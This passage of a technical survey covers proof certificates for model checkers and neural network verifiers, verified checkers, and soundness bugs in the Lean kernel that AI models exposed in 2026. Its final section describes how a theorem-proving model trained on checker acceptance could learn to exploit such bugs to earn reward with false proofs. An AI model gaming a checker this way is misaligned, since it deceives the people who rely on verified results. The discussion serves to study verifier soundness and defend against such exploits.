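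Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates. Rounding can make one state's value slightly inconsistent with its neighbours' values, so the exact check fails even if every value is a true bound. An invalid certificate therefore doesn't prove that the result is wrong. Rounding outward and mixing a small share of the old value into each new one both helped. Exact policy iteration produced only valid certificates. Together, exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of roughly 440 problems within 15 minutes each.

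Producing a certificate took up to about twice as long as an ordinary run for exact policy iteration, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long for interval iteration. Checking the certificates from exact policy iteration with the verified program roughly doubled the total time again and pushed more runs over the limits. The checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for models with up to a million states, and spent much of that time reading the files. Above 10 million states, Storm usually ran out of time before producing a certificate, so the verified program is currently the more practical choice for the largest models in Kohlen and colleagues' test.

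A certificate applies to the chain or MDP that Storm built, and nobody has verified the code that builds it from the user's description. But the checker doesn't depend on how Storm computed the values, so it can catch errors in the numerical code, in the merging of states and in any outside solver. It caught several bugs in Storm while Chatterjee and colleagues were adding the new feature. The certified results can also serve as reference answers for QComp, where some wrong results may have gone unnoticed because there were no reference answers to compare them with.

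## Proof certificates that let a second program check the verdict

A certificate for an MDP gives a value for every state, and a checker can test the states one by one. A neural network has too many allowed inputs to test individually, so a certificate for an UNSAT verdict must contain an argument that covers all of them together. For a SAT verdict, the counterexample serves as the certificate.

According to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025), the leading verifiers for deep neural networks (DNNs) have about 20,000 lines of code each. A second verifier would be just as complicated, but a certificate checker can be much simpler because it doesn't search. It only confirms that each recorded step is valid, without having to choose which neuron to split or how to tighten a bound. The verifier no longer has to be trusted, because a correct checker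 will reject any bad certificate that a bug in the verifier produces.

### The Farkas lemma

Once a verifier has decided which neurons are on and which are off, a ReLU network is linear. The question is then whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. A result named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas provides a short proof whenever the answer is no. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables and each row is one inequality. The system has no solution exactly when there is a list of multipliers λ, one per row, with

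λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Each multiplier is the weight its inequality gets when the inequalities are added together. In the sum, the variables cancel on the left and a negative number remains on the right, giving a false statement such as 0 ≤ −0.5. Any v that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy their sum, so no such v exists.

The small network from the first section computes h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and y = h₁ + h₂ for x between −1 and 1, and the property is that y stays below 1.5. A counterexample would need y ≥ 1.5. In the case where x is at least 0, the constraints include these five:

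| Constraint | Origin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −y ≤ −1.5 | negated property | 1 |
| y − h₁ − h₂ = 0 | output layer | 1 |
| h₁ − x = 0 | first neuron is on | 1 |
| h₂ = 0 | second neuron is off | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | input range | 1 |

Adding the rows gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample. In the other case, h₁ = 0, h₂ + x = 0 and −x ≤ 1 replace the last three rows, and the sum is again 0 ≤ −0.5.

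The checker needs only three tests. It rejects the certificate if an inequality has a negative multiplier, if any variable is left over, or if the number on the right is not below 0. An equation counts as two inequalities, one in each direction, so its multiplier may have either sign. Gokavarapu also proves that a certificate never needs more rows than the number of variables plus one; the example has four variables and uses five rows.

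### Marabou's proof trees

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou to produce such certificates, which they believed no other network verifier could do. Marabou handles the linear part of a query with the simplex method, which multiplies equations by constants and adds them together. It stops when it finds a solution or when one of the resulting equations can't hold within the variables' bounds. Every equation it derives is a weighted sum of the original ones, and the extended version records the weights. When an equation can't hold, its weights, which Isac and colleagues call a Farkas vector, are the proof.

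Marabou's vectors contain weights only for the equations. In the case x ≥ 0, with h₂ = 0 treated as a bound, a weight of −1 on each of the two remaining equations gives

−y + h₂ + x = 0

Because x is at most 1, y is at least 1.5 and h₂ is 0, the left side is at most −0.5 and can't equal 0. The checker gets this limit by taking the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one.

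Marabou also often tightens the variables' bounds thousands of times during the search. Storing a proof of every new bound would take too much memory, so Marabou keeps two vectors for each variable, one explaining its current lower bound and one explaining its current upper bound. Some tightenings depend on the ReLU function and can't be written as weighted sums. For example, if h = ReLU(z) and h is at most 5, then z is also at most 5. Marabou records a step like this as a lemma, together with a Farkas vector for h ≤ 5 and the name of the rule it applied. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules.

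These pieces form a proof tree that mirrors the search. Each split on a neuron creates two branches, one with the neuron on and one with it off, and each leaf contains a Farkas vector for its case. The example network needs one split, on the first neuron. If x is at least 0, the second neuron's input, −x, can't be positive, so the proof includes the lemma h₂ = 0.

The checker first compares the root of the tree with the query and then works down the tree. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two states of a neuron in the query and updates the bounds for each branch. It checks the lemmas along the way and computes the weighted sum at every leaf.

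### How the checker catches a wrong proof

With the input range widened to −2 ≤ x ≤ 1, the property is false, but the faulty verifier from the first section stops after checking the positive half and returns UNSAT. Its proof tree has one leaf instead of two, so the checker rejects the proof.

A worse bug might add a leaf for the negative half by copying the multipliers that worked on the original range. The input bound in that half is −x ≤ 2, so the sum is 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true and so not a contradiction. No other multipliers would work, because x = −2 satisfies every constraint in that half.

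The checker also rejects faulty proofs of true properties. On the original range, suppose the certificate added the inequality x ≤ 1 twice in the leaf for x ≥ 0. The variable x would no longer cancel, and the sum would be x ≤ 0.5, which is not a contradiction. A verdict can therefore be correct even if its certificate is rejected, but it still lacks a proof.

All the rejections in the 2022 experiments were of this kind. Isac and colleagues ran Marabou on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and it returned UNSAT on 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 (about one in 19,000) failed the check. One bad leaf leaves a gap in the whole proof, so the failures affected 16 of the 113 verdicts (14%). The researchers passed the 77 leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which showed in under 20 seconds each that none had a solution. So Marabou's verdicts were correct, and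 rounding probably caused the faulty vectors.

This suggests using a fast verifier for most of the search and a slower, more exact solver to repair the few leaves that fail.

### The size of proofs

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. The full slowdown is probably larger, because Isac and colleagues switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record their steps.

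Memory is a bigger problem, because a proof of UNSAT may need a separate leaf for each of an enormous number of cases, whereas a counterexample is always short. No known method always produces short UNSAT proofs. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so such a method would settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP equals coNP.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that the proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries with a 16-gigabyte limit. Much of the memory held lemmas that the finished proof never used. They therefore made Marabou work backwards from each leaf, find the lemmas that that leaf's Farkas vector depends on, and delete the rest.

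A second step removes lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the example, the sum at the leaf is 0 ≤ −0.5. If Marabou had started with x ≤ 1.4 and later used a lemma to tighten it to x ≤ 1, using the original bound at the leaf would give 0 ≤ −0.1. This is still a contradiction, so the lemma is unnecessary. An error in this procedure can't make a false verdict pass, because the checker still tests the shortened proof.

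The table gives averages per query, with both steps applied. Proof size is the number of vectors, counting leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66.4 s | 7.8 s | +10.7% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 | 51,284 | 13.8 s | 2.6 s | +6.9% |
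| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s | +23.9% |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +5.4% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +1.7% |

On CORA, checking a full-size proof took longer than the verification itself, which averaged 1,278 seconds, so a simple checker isn't necessarily fast. Deleting the unused lemmas prevented every memory failure on ACAS Xu. The number of queries with a finished UNSAT proof rose from 82 to 107, although 29 queries ran out of time instead.

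### A checker with its own proof of correctness

The 2022 checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new version used exact arithmetic and was about 150 times slower than the original.

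Two years later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the checker is sound (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*). If the checker accepts a tree, no assignment of values satisfies the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at the root. The two main parts of the proof show that a valid Farkas vector at a leaf rules out every solution there, and that any solution of the parent case at a split also solves at least one of the two branches. A solution at the root would therefore also be a solution at some leaf, which the Farkas vectors rule out.

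The checker accepted all 456 proofs in the test, 276 from queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions and 180 from queries about a robot controller. The C++ checker also accepted all of them.

| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the answer | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

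The verified checker took almost five times as long as Marabou took to solve the query. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this partly to exact arithmetic and partly to slow data structures, such as simple lists, that are easy to reason about. A few minutes of checking would be acceptable for a controller that will run for years, but these networks are tiny, with 137 and 32 ReLU neurons, and the tests left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more.

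The checker doesn't support the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLU constraints, so Marabou had to run with them switched off. Larger networks need such lemmas to keep the number of splits manageable. The guarantee also depends on Imandra, since theorem provers can have bugs too.

### Certificates from the faster verifiers

Marabou did not take part in VNN-COMP 2026. Unlike Marabou, the leading tools close most cases by bound propagation, usually on a graphics processor, and don't record Farkas vectors. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, suggested that the tool's search could produce proofs with little extra work. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer later adapted both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN to produce proofs.

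This certificate lists only the cases that the verifier closed. For the example network, it would have two entries, one with the first neuron on and one with it off. The checker confirms that the cases form a complete tree and builds the equations for each case from the network's ONNX file. It then uses the optimiser Gurobi to check whether each case has a solution.

Duong and colleagues tested this on 400 true properties of 16 ReLU networks, the largest with 1.7 million parameters. They allowed 1,000 seconds for verifying the property and for producing and checking the proof.

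| Networks | NeuralSAT with the new checker | Marabou with its own checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (200 properties) | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional (200 properties) | 177 | 1 |
| Total | 363 (91%) | 70 (18%) |

In exchange for this gain, the checker is harder to trust. It has only 800 lines of Python, but it leaves the hardest part of its work to Gurobi, a large commercial program that uses rounded arithmetic. A listed case can still have many undecided neurons, several hundred on average, so Gurobi may have to search as well as calculate. Rounding in optimisers of this kind has already caused false UNSATs in MIPVerify. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against such errors. It would be better to have Gurobi return a Farkas vector for each case it rejects, and then test that vector in exact arithmetic.

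This checker would still catch many bugs in the verifiers. For example, if it were given the right equation for average pooling, it would find a solution in any case that auto_LiRPA's faulty rule had wrongly closed, and reject the proof. But the current version covers only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers. It doesn't support residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, although Duong and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to adding them.

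### Proofs for bound propagation

In principle, bound propagation could supply the missing multipliers. In the example network, adding the two sloping upper bounds to the negated property and the output equation again gives 0 ≤ −0.5, without a split:

−y ≤ −1.5
y − h₁ − h₂ = 0
h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2
h₂ + x/2 ≤ 1/2

However, the checker has to derive each of the last two lines from the ReLU rule and the range of the neuron's input, because these lines are not part of the network. The input range also needs its own proof. In a deep network, the ranges in one layer depend on the bounds in earlier layers, so the certificate has to justify a long chain of steps. Gokavarapu sets out rules for certifying such steps in exact fractions and illustrates them with small examples. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues list proofs for this kind of reasoning as future work for Marabou.

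Another way to reduce the work is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the certificate into two parts. One proves that the smaller network has the property, and the other proves that the smaller network's outputs include every output the original can produce.

Suppose the example network also had a third neuron and its output were

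y = h₁ + h₂ + 0.1 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

For x between −1 and 1, the new term lies between 0 and 0.05. The smaller network replaces the third neuron with an unknown number from that range. The certificate must show that the range is correct and that h₁ + h₂ plus any number in it stays below 1.5. If the range is too wide for the proof to succeed, the method restores some of the detail and tries again.

A fast verifier that doesn't produce proofs can search for a small enough network that passes, so the slower proof-producing tool runs only after one is found. Elboher and colleagues describe this as work in progress and leave experiments for later, so nobody yet knows how much time it would save.

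### Certificates from SMT solvers

SMT solvers need certificates for many kinds of reasoning besides linear arithmetic. Alethe, a standard format that several tools support, records a proof as a sequence of steps. Each step names a rule and the earlier steps it relies on, and the last one derives a contradiction. cvc5 also has its own format, CPC, which a C++ program called Ethos can check.

In the tests reported in *Lean-SMT* (2025), Ethos verified 98% of cvc5's proofs. Its trusted base includes its own core and the file that defines CPC's rules. If that file contained the faulty rule from the section on SMT solvers, which replaces y · (x / y) with x, Ethos would accept proofs that used it. Lean-SMT avoids this weakness by rebuilding the proof inside the proof assistant Lean. On most benchmarks, it took at most ten times as long as Ethos to check the proof. Both tools skip "holes", steps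 that the solver doesn't justify in detail. A third checker, SMTCoq, comes from a formally verified program but supports only part of Alethe.

General SMT solvers are too slow to verify most networks, but network verifiers can use the solvers' proof formats. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) built PICID, which combines Marabou with the Boolean solver CaDiCaL and merges the records of both into a single proof in the Alethe format. An existing checker, Carcara, then tests the proof in exact arithmetic. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID, and other researchers maintain and use it.

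PICID also uses its proofs to speed up the search. When it closes a case, it works out which neuron states the proof depends on and avoids that combination from then on, as the SMT solver in the earlier example did with h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0. Each learned combination comes with its own proof, so a mistake in that step, such as leaving out a neuron, would show up in the certificate.

More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. On one query, PICID returned an unsound result, and the proof record pointed to the steps that might have caused it. Such a record is more useful to a developer than a disagreement between two tools, which doesn't show where either went wrong.

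| System | Verifier | What checks a leaf | Arithmetic of the check | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isac and colleagues, 2022 | Marabou | C++ program | floating-point | ReLU |
| Desmartin and colleagues, 2025 | Marabou | formally verified program | exact | ReLU, without ReLU-based lemmas |
| Duong and colleagues, 2025 | NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN | Python program and Gurobi | floating-point | ReLU, fully connected or convolutional |
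| PICID | Marabou with CaDiCaL | Carcara | exact | ReLU |

By 2025, Marabou's own proofs also covered two other piecewise-linear functions, LeakyReLU and max pooling. None of the four systems handles smooth functions such as tanh, or the attention layers of transformers. All 29 of Marabou's false UNSATs on SoundnessBench were on tanh and transformer networks. Researchers have tested certificates mainly on the networks that verifiers handle best, so the small number of wrong verdicts that certificates have exposed so far is weak evidence that verifiers rarely make mistakes.

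### Why VNN-COMP does not require proofs

If VNN-COMP required proofs, as the SAT Competition does, it would no longer depend on competitors to expose false UNSATs, but the tools aren't ready. For their work on proof size, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues used every VNN-COMP benchmark that the proof-producing Marabou could reasonably handle. There were four, and they used only some of the queries from one. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks.

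The field also lacks a common proof format. Marabou's original proofs, the case lists of Duong and colleagues, and PICID's Alethe files each need a different checker. SAT solvers work only with true-or-false variables, so a small set of proof rules covers most of their reasoning, but a network verifier may need rules for every type of layer and every way of tightening a bound. If the organisers required proofs now, they would have to drop many benchmarks or exclude most of the leading tools, so a general requirement is realistic only in the longer term.

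The organisers could start a voluntary scheme sooner, giving extra credit for checked proofs on ReLU benchmarks, which would encourage developers to support a shared format. This would not help with the verdicts that most need checking, such as the UNSATs on vision transformers that only ACT returned in 2026, because no existing format covers those networks.

### What a certificate leaves unchecked

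A certificate proves that a set of equations and bounds has no solution, but it doesn't prove that those equations describe the right network. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts to record a proof, and the certificate doesn't cover this step. If a bug there replaced the input range −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the checker would accept a valid proof about the wrong range. Marabou also finds some queries to be UNSAT while simplifying them, and it produces no proof for those. PICID has the same gap.

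Duong and colleagues' checker reads the ONNX file itself, so a mistake in the verifier's translation can't cause it to accept a wrong verdict. But its own translation also has to be correct, which can't be proved because ONNX has no formal semantics. The checker also can't detect a mistake in the specification file, such as a wrong limit on the output, because the certificate is then a valid proof of the wrong property.

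Exact arithmetic in the checker solves only part of the rounding problem. The backdoored networks of Zombori and colleagues misbehave even in exact arithmetic, so no valid Farkas vector exists and an exact checker would reject any proof that they are safe. But the networks of Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity misbehave only under a particular machine's rounding, so a valid certificate can exist even though the deployed network violates the property. To rule this out, the equations in the certificate would have to describe that machine's rounding, and none of these systems does that.

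## Proving the verifiers correct, and bugs in proof assistants

Certificates have to be produced and checked for every query. The alternative is to prove once that the verifier never returns a false UNSAT, and then run it without certificates. Kohlen and colleagues did this for interval iteration with almost no loss of speed. None of the leading neural network verifiers has such a proof, but researchers have proved parts of some tools correct.

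These proofs concern either the mathematics of a bounding rule or the code that runs. A proof of the mathematics would not have revealed the average pooling bug in auto_LiRPA. The rule, that an average lies between the average of the lower bounds and the average of the upper bounds, is easy to prove, but the code applied it to the wrong values.

### Proofs about bounding rules

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* presents ProveSound, which uses an SMT solver to check rules written in the ConstraintFlow language. The upper line for an unstable ReLU neuron is an easy case. The solver looks for numbers l < 0 < u and l ≤ z ≤ u with

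ReLU(z) > u(z − l) / (u − l)

No allowed values of l, u and z put the line below ReLU(z). If z is at least 0, the line exceeds z by l(z − u) / (u − l), which can't be negative because l and z − u are both at most 0. If z is negative, ReLU(z) is 0 and the line is at least 0. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, and the rule is sound for every such neuron in every network. If someone left out the −l in the numerator, the solver could return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, where the line is at 0.5 and ReLU(z) is 1.

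Rules that repeat a step through a network are harder to check. To get a tight bound, DeepPoly starts with a neuron's weighted sum and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's own linear bound, then repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The number of repetitions depends on the network, but the solver isn't given a particular network. A single graph containing every possible network would be far too big, since even 10,000 neurons allow about 100 million connections.

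ProveSound avoids this problem by using a "symbolic DNN", which represents any part of any network to which the rule could apply. The specification includes a condition that should hold throughout, for example that the expression never exceeds the neuron's value. If the solver shows that one replacement preserves the condition, any number of replacements will too. The result covers networks with any number of layers, each with millions of parameters.

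ProveSound's trusted base includes the SMT solver, and a false UNSAT from the solver would approve a wrong rule. The rules are also stated over exact real numbers, and ProveSound doesn't examine the libraries that implement the rules. Its developers explain that two of these libraries, auto_LiRPA and ERAN, are large programs full of low-level memory operations, which ordinary program verifiers can't handle.

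### TorchLean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses the gap between the rule and the network. It defines the network, runs it and bounds its outputs inside Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The user writes a network in a style close to PyTorch, and TorchLean turns it into a graph G of basic operations. Each operation has one fixed definition, but the numbers that flow through the graph can be exact, rounded or intervals. The soundness of interval bounds then becomes a statement about two readings of the same graph:

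if x ∈ X, then G(x) over the real numbers ∈ G(X) over intervals

For the small network with output |x|, the real reading of G at x = −1 gives 1, and the interval reading on [−1, 1] gives [0, 2]. A network written in TorchLean doesn't need to be translated into ONNX, so ONNX's missing semantics don't affect it.

TorchLean computes interval bounds and CROWN-style linear bounds on this graph. If an outside verifier supplies the bounds, TorchLean checks them against the graph as a certificate. George and colleagues also proved that their gradient computation is correct for any well-formed graph whose individual operations have correct derivatives. Gradients matter for networks that model physical laws, because the property being verified may concern how fast the output changes as well as the output itself.

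Much of the benefit comes from ruling out ordinary mistakes. The size of each array is part of its type in Lean, so layers that don't fit together won't compile. The mask in an attention layer, which sets the parts of the input the layer may use, is part of the operation's definition. A network with the wrong mask or padding setting usually still runs, and a verifier still returns a verdict, but the verdict is about a different calculation than the one intended.

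TorchLean's proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors. TorchLean calls that code through a marked interface and assumes that the code matches the definitions, so practical soundness remains a problem for most deployed networks.

### The partitioning engine of VeRAPAk

Branch and bound can also go wrong outside the bound computations, by losing a case. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that this can't happen in VeRAPAk, a verifier written in Python. VeRAPAk keeps a queue of undecided input regions and passes each one to a plugged-in verifier, such as ERAN. If the result is "unknown", VeRAPAk cuts the region into smaller ones, searches them for counterexamples and puts them back in the queue.

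The engine picks the widest dimensions and cuts each into d equal slices. With d = 4, a region 10 wide and 8 high becomes 16 rectangles of 2.5 by 2. Davis and colleagues modelled this procedure in Dafny, which relied on the SMT solver Z3 for the proofs. They proved that the pieces stay inside the region, overlap only at their edges and have volumes that add up to the region's volume, which together rule out gaps.

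They also proved that the main loop ends, even if the plugged-in verifier always returns "unknown". With exact numbers, an interval could be halved forever, but the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹. An interval of width 2 reaches that limit after 150 halvings, so five inputs allow at most 750. The proof rules out an infinite loop but doesn't guarantee that the loop ends in a practical amount of time, because 750 successive halvings could produce up to 2⁷⁵⁰ regions, or about 6 × 10²²⁵.

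The model has about 100 lines of program logic and 300 lines of help for the solver, and Z3 checks all of it in just over two minutes. The proof assumes that the plugged-in verifier is right whenever it labels a region safe, and that NumPy, a widely used numerical library, correctly sorts the dimensions by width. An error in ERAN's bounds would therefore carry over to VeRAPAk's verdict.

Since the proof is about the Dafny model, Davis and colleagues turned the proved properties into tests of the Python program. They ran 100,000 generated regions through each function they tested and found no violations. But to allow for rounding, the tests tolerate relative differences of up to one part in 10,000, which could hide a real gap. The published algorithm divides the width by d, the number of slices, and adds the result to the lower end of each slice to get the upper end. With three decimal places,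 cutting the range from 0 to 1 into three gives slices that end at 0.333, 0.666 and 0.999, leaving the strip from 0.999 to 1 uncovered. In 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, such a strip would be far too thin for the tests to detect, but a counterexample at the edge of the allowed range could fall into it. Copying the region's own upper end into the last slice would close the gap at that edge.

### A proved program under attack

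A file compressor gives better evidence of what a proof achieves in running code. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. An agent running Anthropic's Claude received the code without its theorems and documentation, so that it wouldn't know the code had been proved correct.

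The agent ran almost 106 million tests with 16 fuzzers and found no memory errors in the compressor's own code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive headers, which crashed because it relied on the size given in a tiny file's header, which was in the exabytes. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program requested a block of memory close to the largest possible size, the runtime's size calculation overflowed and it reserved only a few bytes.

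A verifier proved correct in Lean would depend on the same runtime. Bugs in that runtime are rarer than bugs in a typical verifier, but they affect every program built on it.

### Kernels

The proofs also need a trustworthy checker. ProveSound and Dafny rely on SMT solvers, which are large programs with a record of soundness bugs. The widely used proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq each rely on a much smaller program called a kernel.

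A proof in Lean can come from a person, an AI model or a tactic, which is a program that searches for proofs. Mistakes by any of them are tolerable because each must produce a complete proof in a basic formal language, and Lean's kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic can fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty.

A soundness bug in the kernel removes this protection. Logicians write False for a statement that can never hold, and in ordinary logic every other statement follows from it. If the kernel accepts a proof of False, a user can therefore prove that any network is both safe and not safe.

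Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just Lean. The bugs are not new, but in 2026 AI models began to find them in quick succession.

### The Lean bugs of July 2026

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A proof may introduce temporary names, as in "let n be any number", but a finished declaration must not contain a name that nothing defines. Lean's kernel checked this for definitions and theorems but not for "opaque" declarations, whose contents are hidden from the rest of the development. Lean (2026) released the fix on 22 July in version 4.32.1. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had cruder ways to cheat.

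Lean's developers recommend another tool, comparator, for proofs from untrusted sources. It builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and replays it in a fresh kernel outside the sandbox. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but the next bug did.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained what had happened in a postmortem. The forum user skybrian posted long extracts from it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

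The flaw concerned data types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To check such a type, the kernel generates a simplified helper type. Some types have a parameter that none of their values uses, and the kernel dropped these parameters from the helper type without first checking them, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Lean's front end, which translates what users write, does check these parameters, so the attacker had to send the declaration directly to the kernel.

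On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. The developers had a fix ready one hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The postmortem classifies the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

### How one proof passed two checkers

Lean has several other kernels. The main independent one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. Lean's developers also run an "arena" to which anyone can submit a kernel for differential testing (Lean, 2026).

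nanoda did not have the flaw in issue #14576, yet the Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. That version had an unrelated flaw. When an expression extracted one component from a compound object, nanoda didn't check that the expression named the right type.

The disproof relied on both flaws. Lean's kernel didn't check the expression in a certain position, while nanoda checked it but accepted one kind of invalid expression. The disproof had that kind of expression in that position. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda flaw, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the report about Lean, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

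A second checker protects very well against accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger a flaw in both programs. It protects less well against an attacker, who can search for flaws deliberately instead of hitting them by chance. The attacker still has more work to do, because they must find a flaw in each checker and a proof that exploits both.

lean4lean would not have helped with the Collatz disproof. Its code for these data types is a port of the official kernel's code, and the flaw came with it.

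In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False in Lean, which the company's internal models had found. Lean's developers fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August, and the notes for Lean's September release describe how other kernels handled them.

| Flaw in Lean | Fixed | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | 28 July | not affected, but an old version accepted the disproof | affected |
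| Remembered equalities | 21 August | rejected the false proofs | not reported |
| Test for propositions | 21 August | accepted the false proof | believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | 21 August | not affected | not reported |

The flaw in the second row came from an optimization in the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal. The test sometimes misses an equality, which is harmless by itself. To save time, the kernel stored the results that a equals b and b equals c, and concluded that a equals c even if the test would have missed this. The result of a test then depended on what the kernel had checked before, and a crafted input could use this inconsistency to derive False.

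The third row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on two kernels. A test for whether a term is a proposition returned "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the term. Although different programmers wrote nanoda in a different language, it had the same flaw, so it accepted the resulting proof too, and no second flaw was needed.

The last row shows a different kind of dependence, because the overflow was in the Lean runtime. It could affect any kernel written in Lean, however carefully its author had checked the logic. On current evidence, running up-to-date versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean together would have stopped every false proof whose outcome the notes report.

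### A contradiction from compiled code

Lean can accept a false theorem even with a correct kernel if the proof relies on compiled code. The kernel calculates slowly because it justifies every step, so Lean lets a proof run a calculation as ordinary compiled code and add the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits used a mismatch between two versions of a Lean function to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the function extracts a piece of a text. If the piece starts at an extremely high position, the logical definition gives an empty text, while the compiled code returned the entire original. A proof that used both versions could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including Fermat's theorem,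 follows from that contradiction.

Lean's editor showed the blue check marks that indicate a finished proof. The associated memory error was fixed about three hours after the report, and a volunteer removed the remaining mismatch after five days. A user could have spotted the trick without knowing about the bug, because a standard command that lists the axioms behind a theorem printed an extra one from the compiled calculation.

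Developers of a neural network verifier in Lean would be strongly tempted to use this feature, because bounding a large network takes billions of arithmetic operations. Using it would add Lean's compiler to the trusted base, along with every function whose compiled version differs from its definition. According to Lean's guidance, external checkers also can't confirm such proofs, because they have no access to the compiler.

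### Searching for bugs and searching for acceptance

This record is arguably good news. Within about two months, AI models exposed flaws that years of ordinary use had not, and the developers fixed most of them quickly. The developers also looked for similar flaws on their own. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 list 12 changes to the kernel and related code, two of which fixed bugs that affected users of comparator. The September release added a check of definitions that the kernel generates itself and had previously trusted. A kernel is small enough for this work to make a real difference, but a full network verifier would have much more code to search.

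In a separate experiment, *In search of falsehood*, Tristan Stérin had AI agents look for proofs of a contradiction in Rocq as well as in Lean.

The other reading is that bugs in proof assistants matter more when developers train AI models to prove theorems. A model tries many proofs, and training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, so a false proof that exploits a bug gets the same reward as a real one. Mathematicians who want to know whether a theorem is true will almost never stumble on a bug that requires a bizarre data type, but a model trained to get proofs accepted may find the bug and learn to use it. The training loop for a learned Lyapunov function has the same weakness.

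Acceptance by Lean is also more valuable than it used to be. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that researchers now use it to claim a theorem before they have written an explanation for other people. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is genuine, has 13 million lines. Nobody will read them all, so software would have to catch any exploit hidden in a proof of that size.

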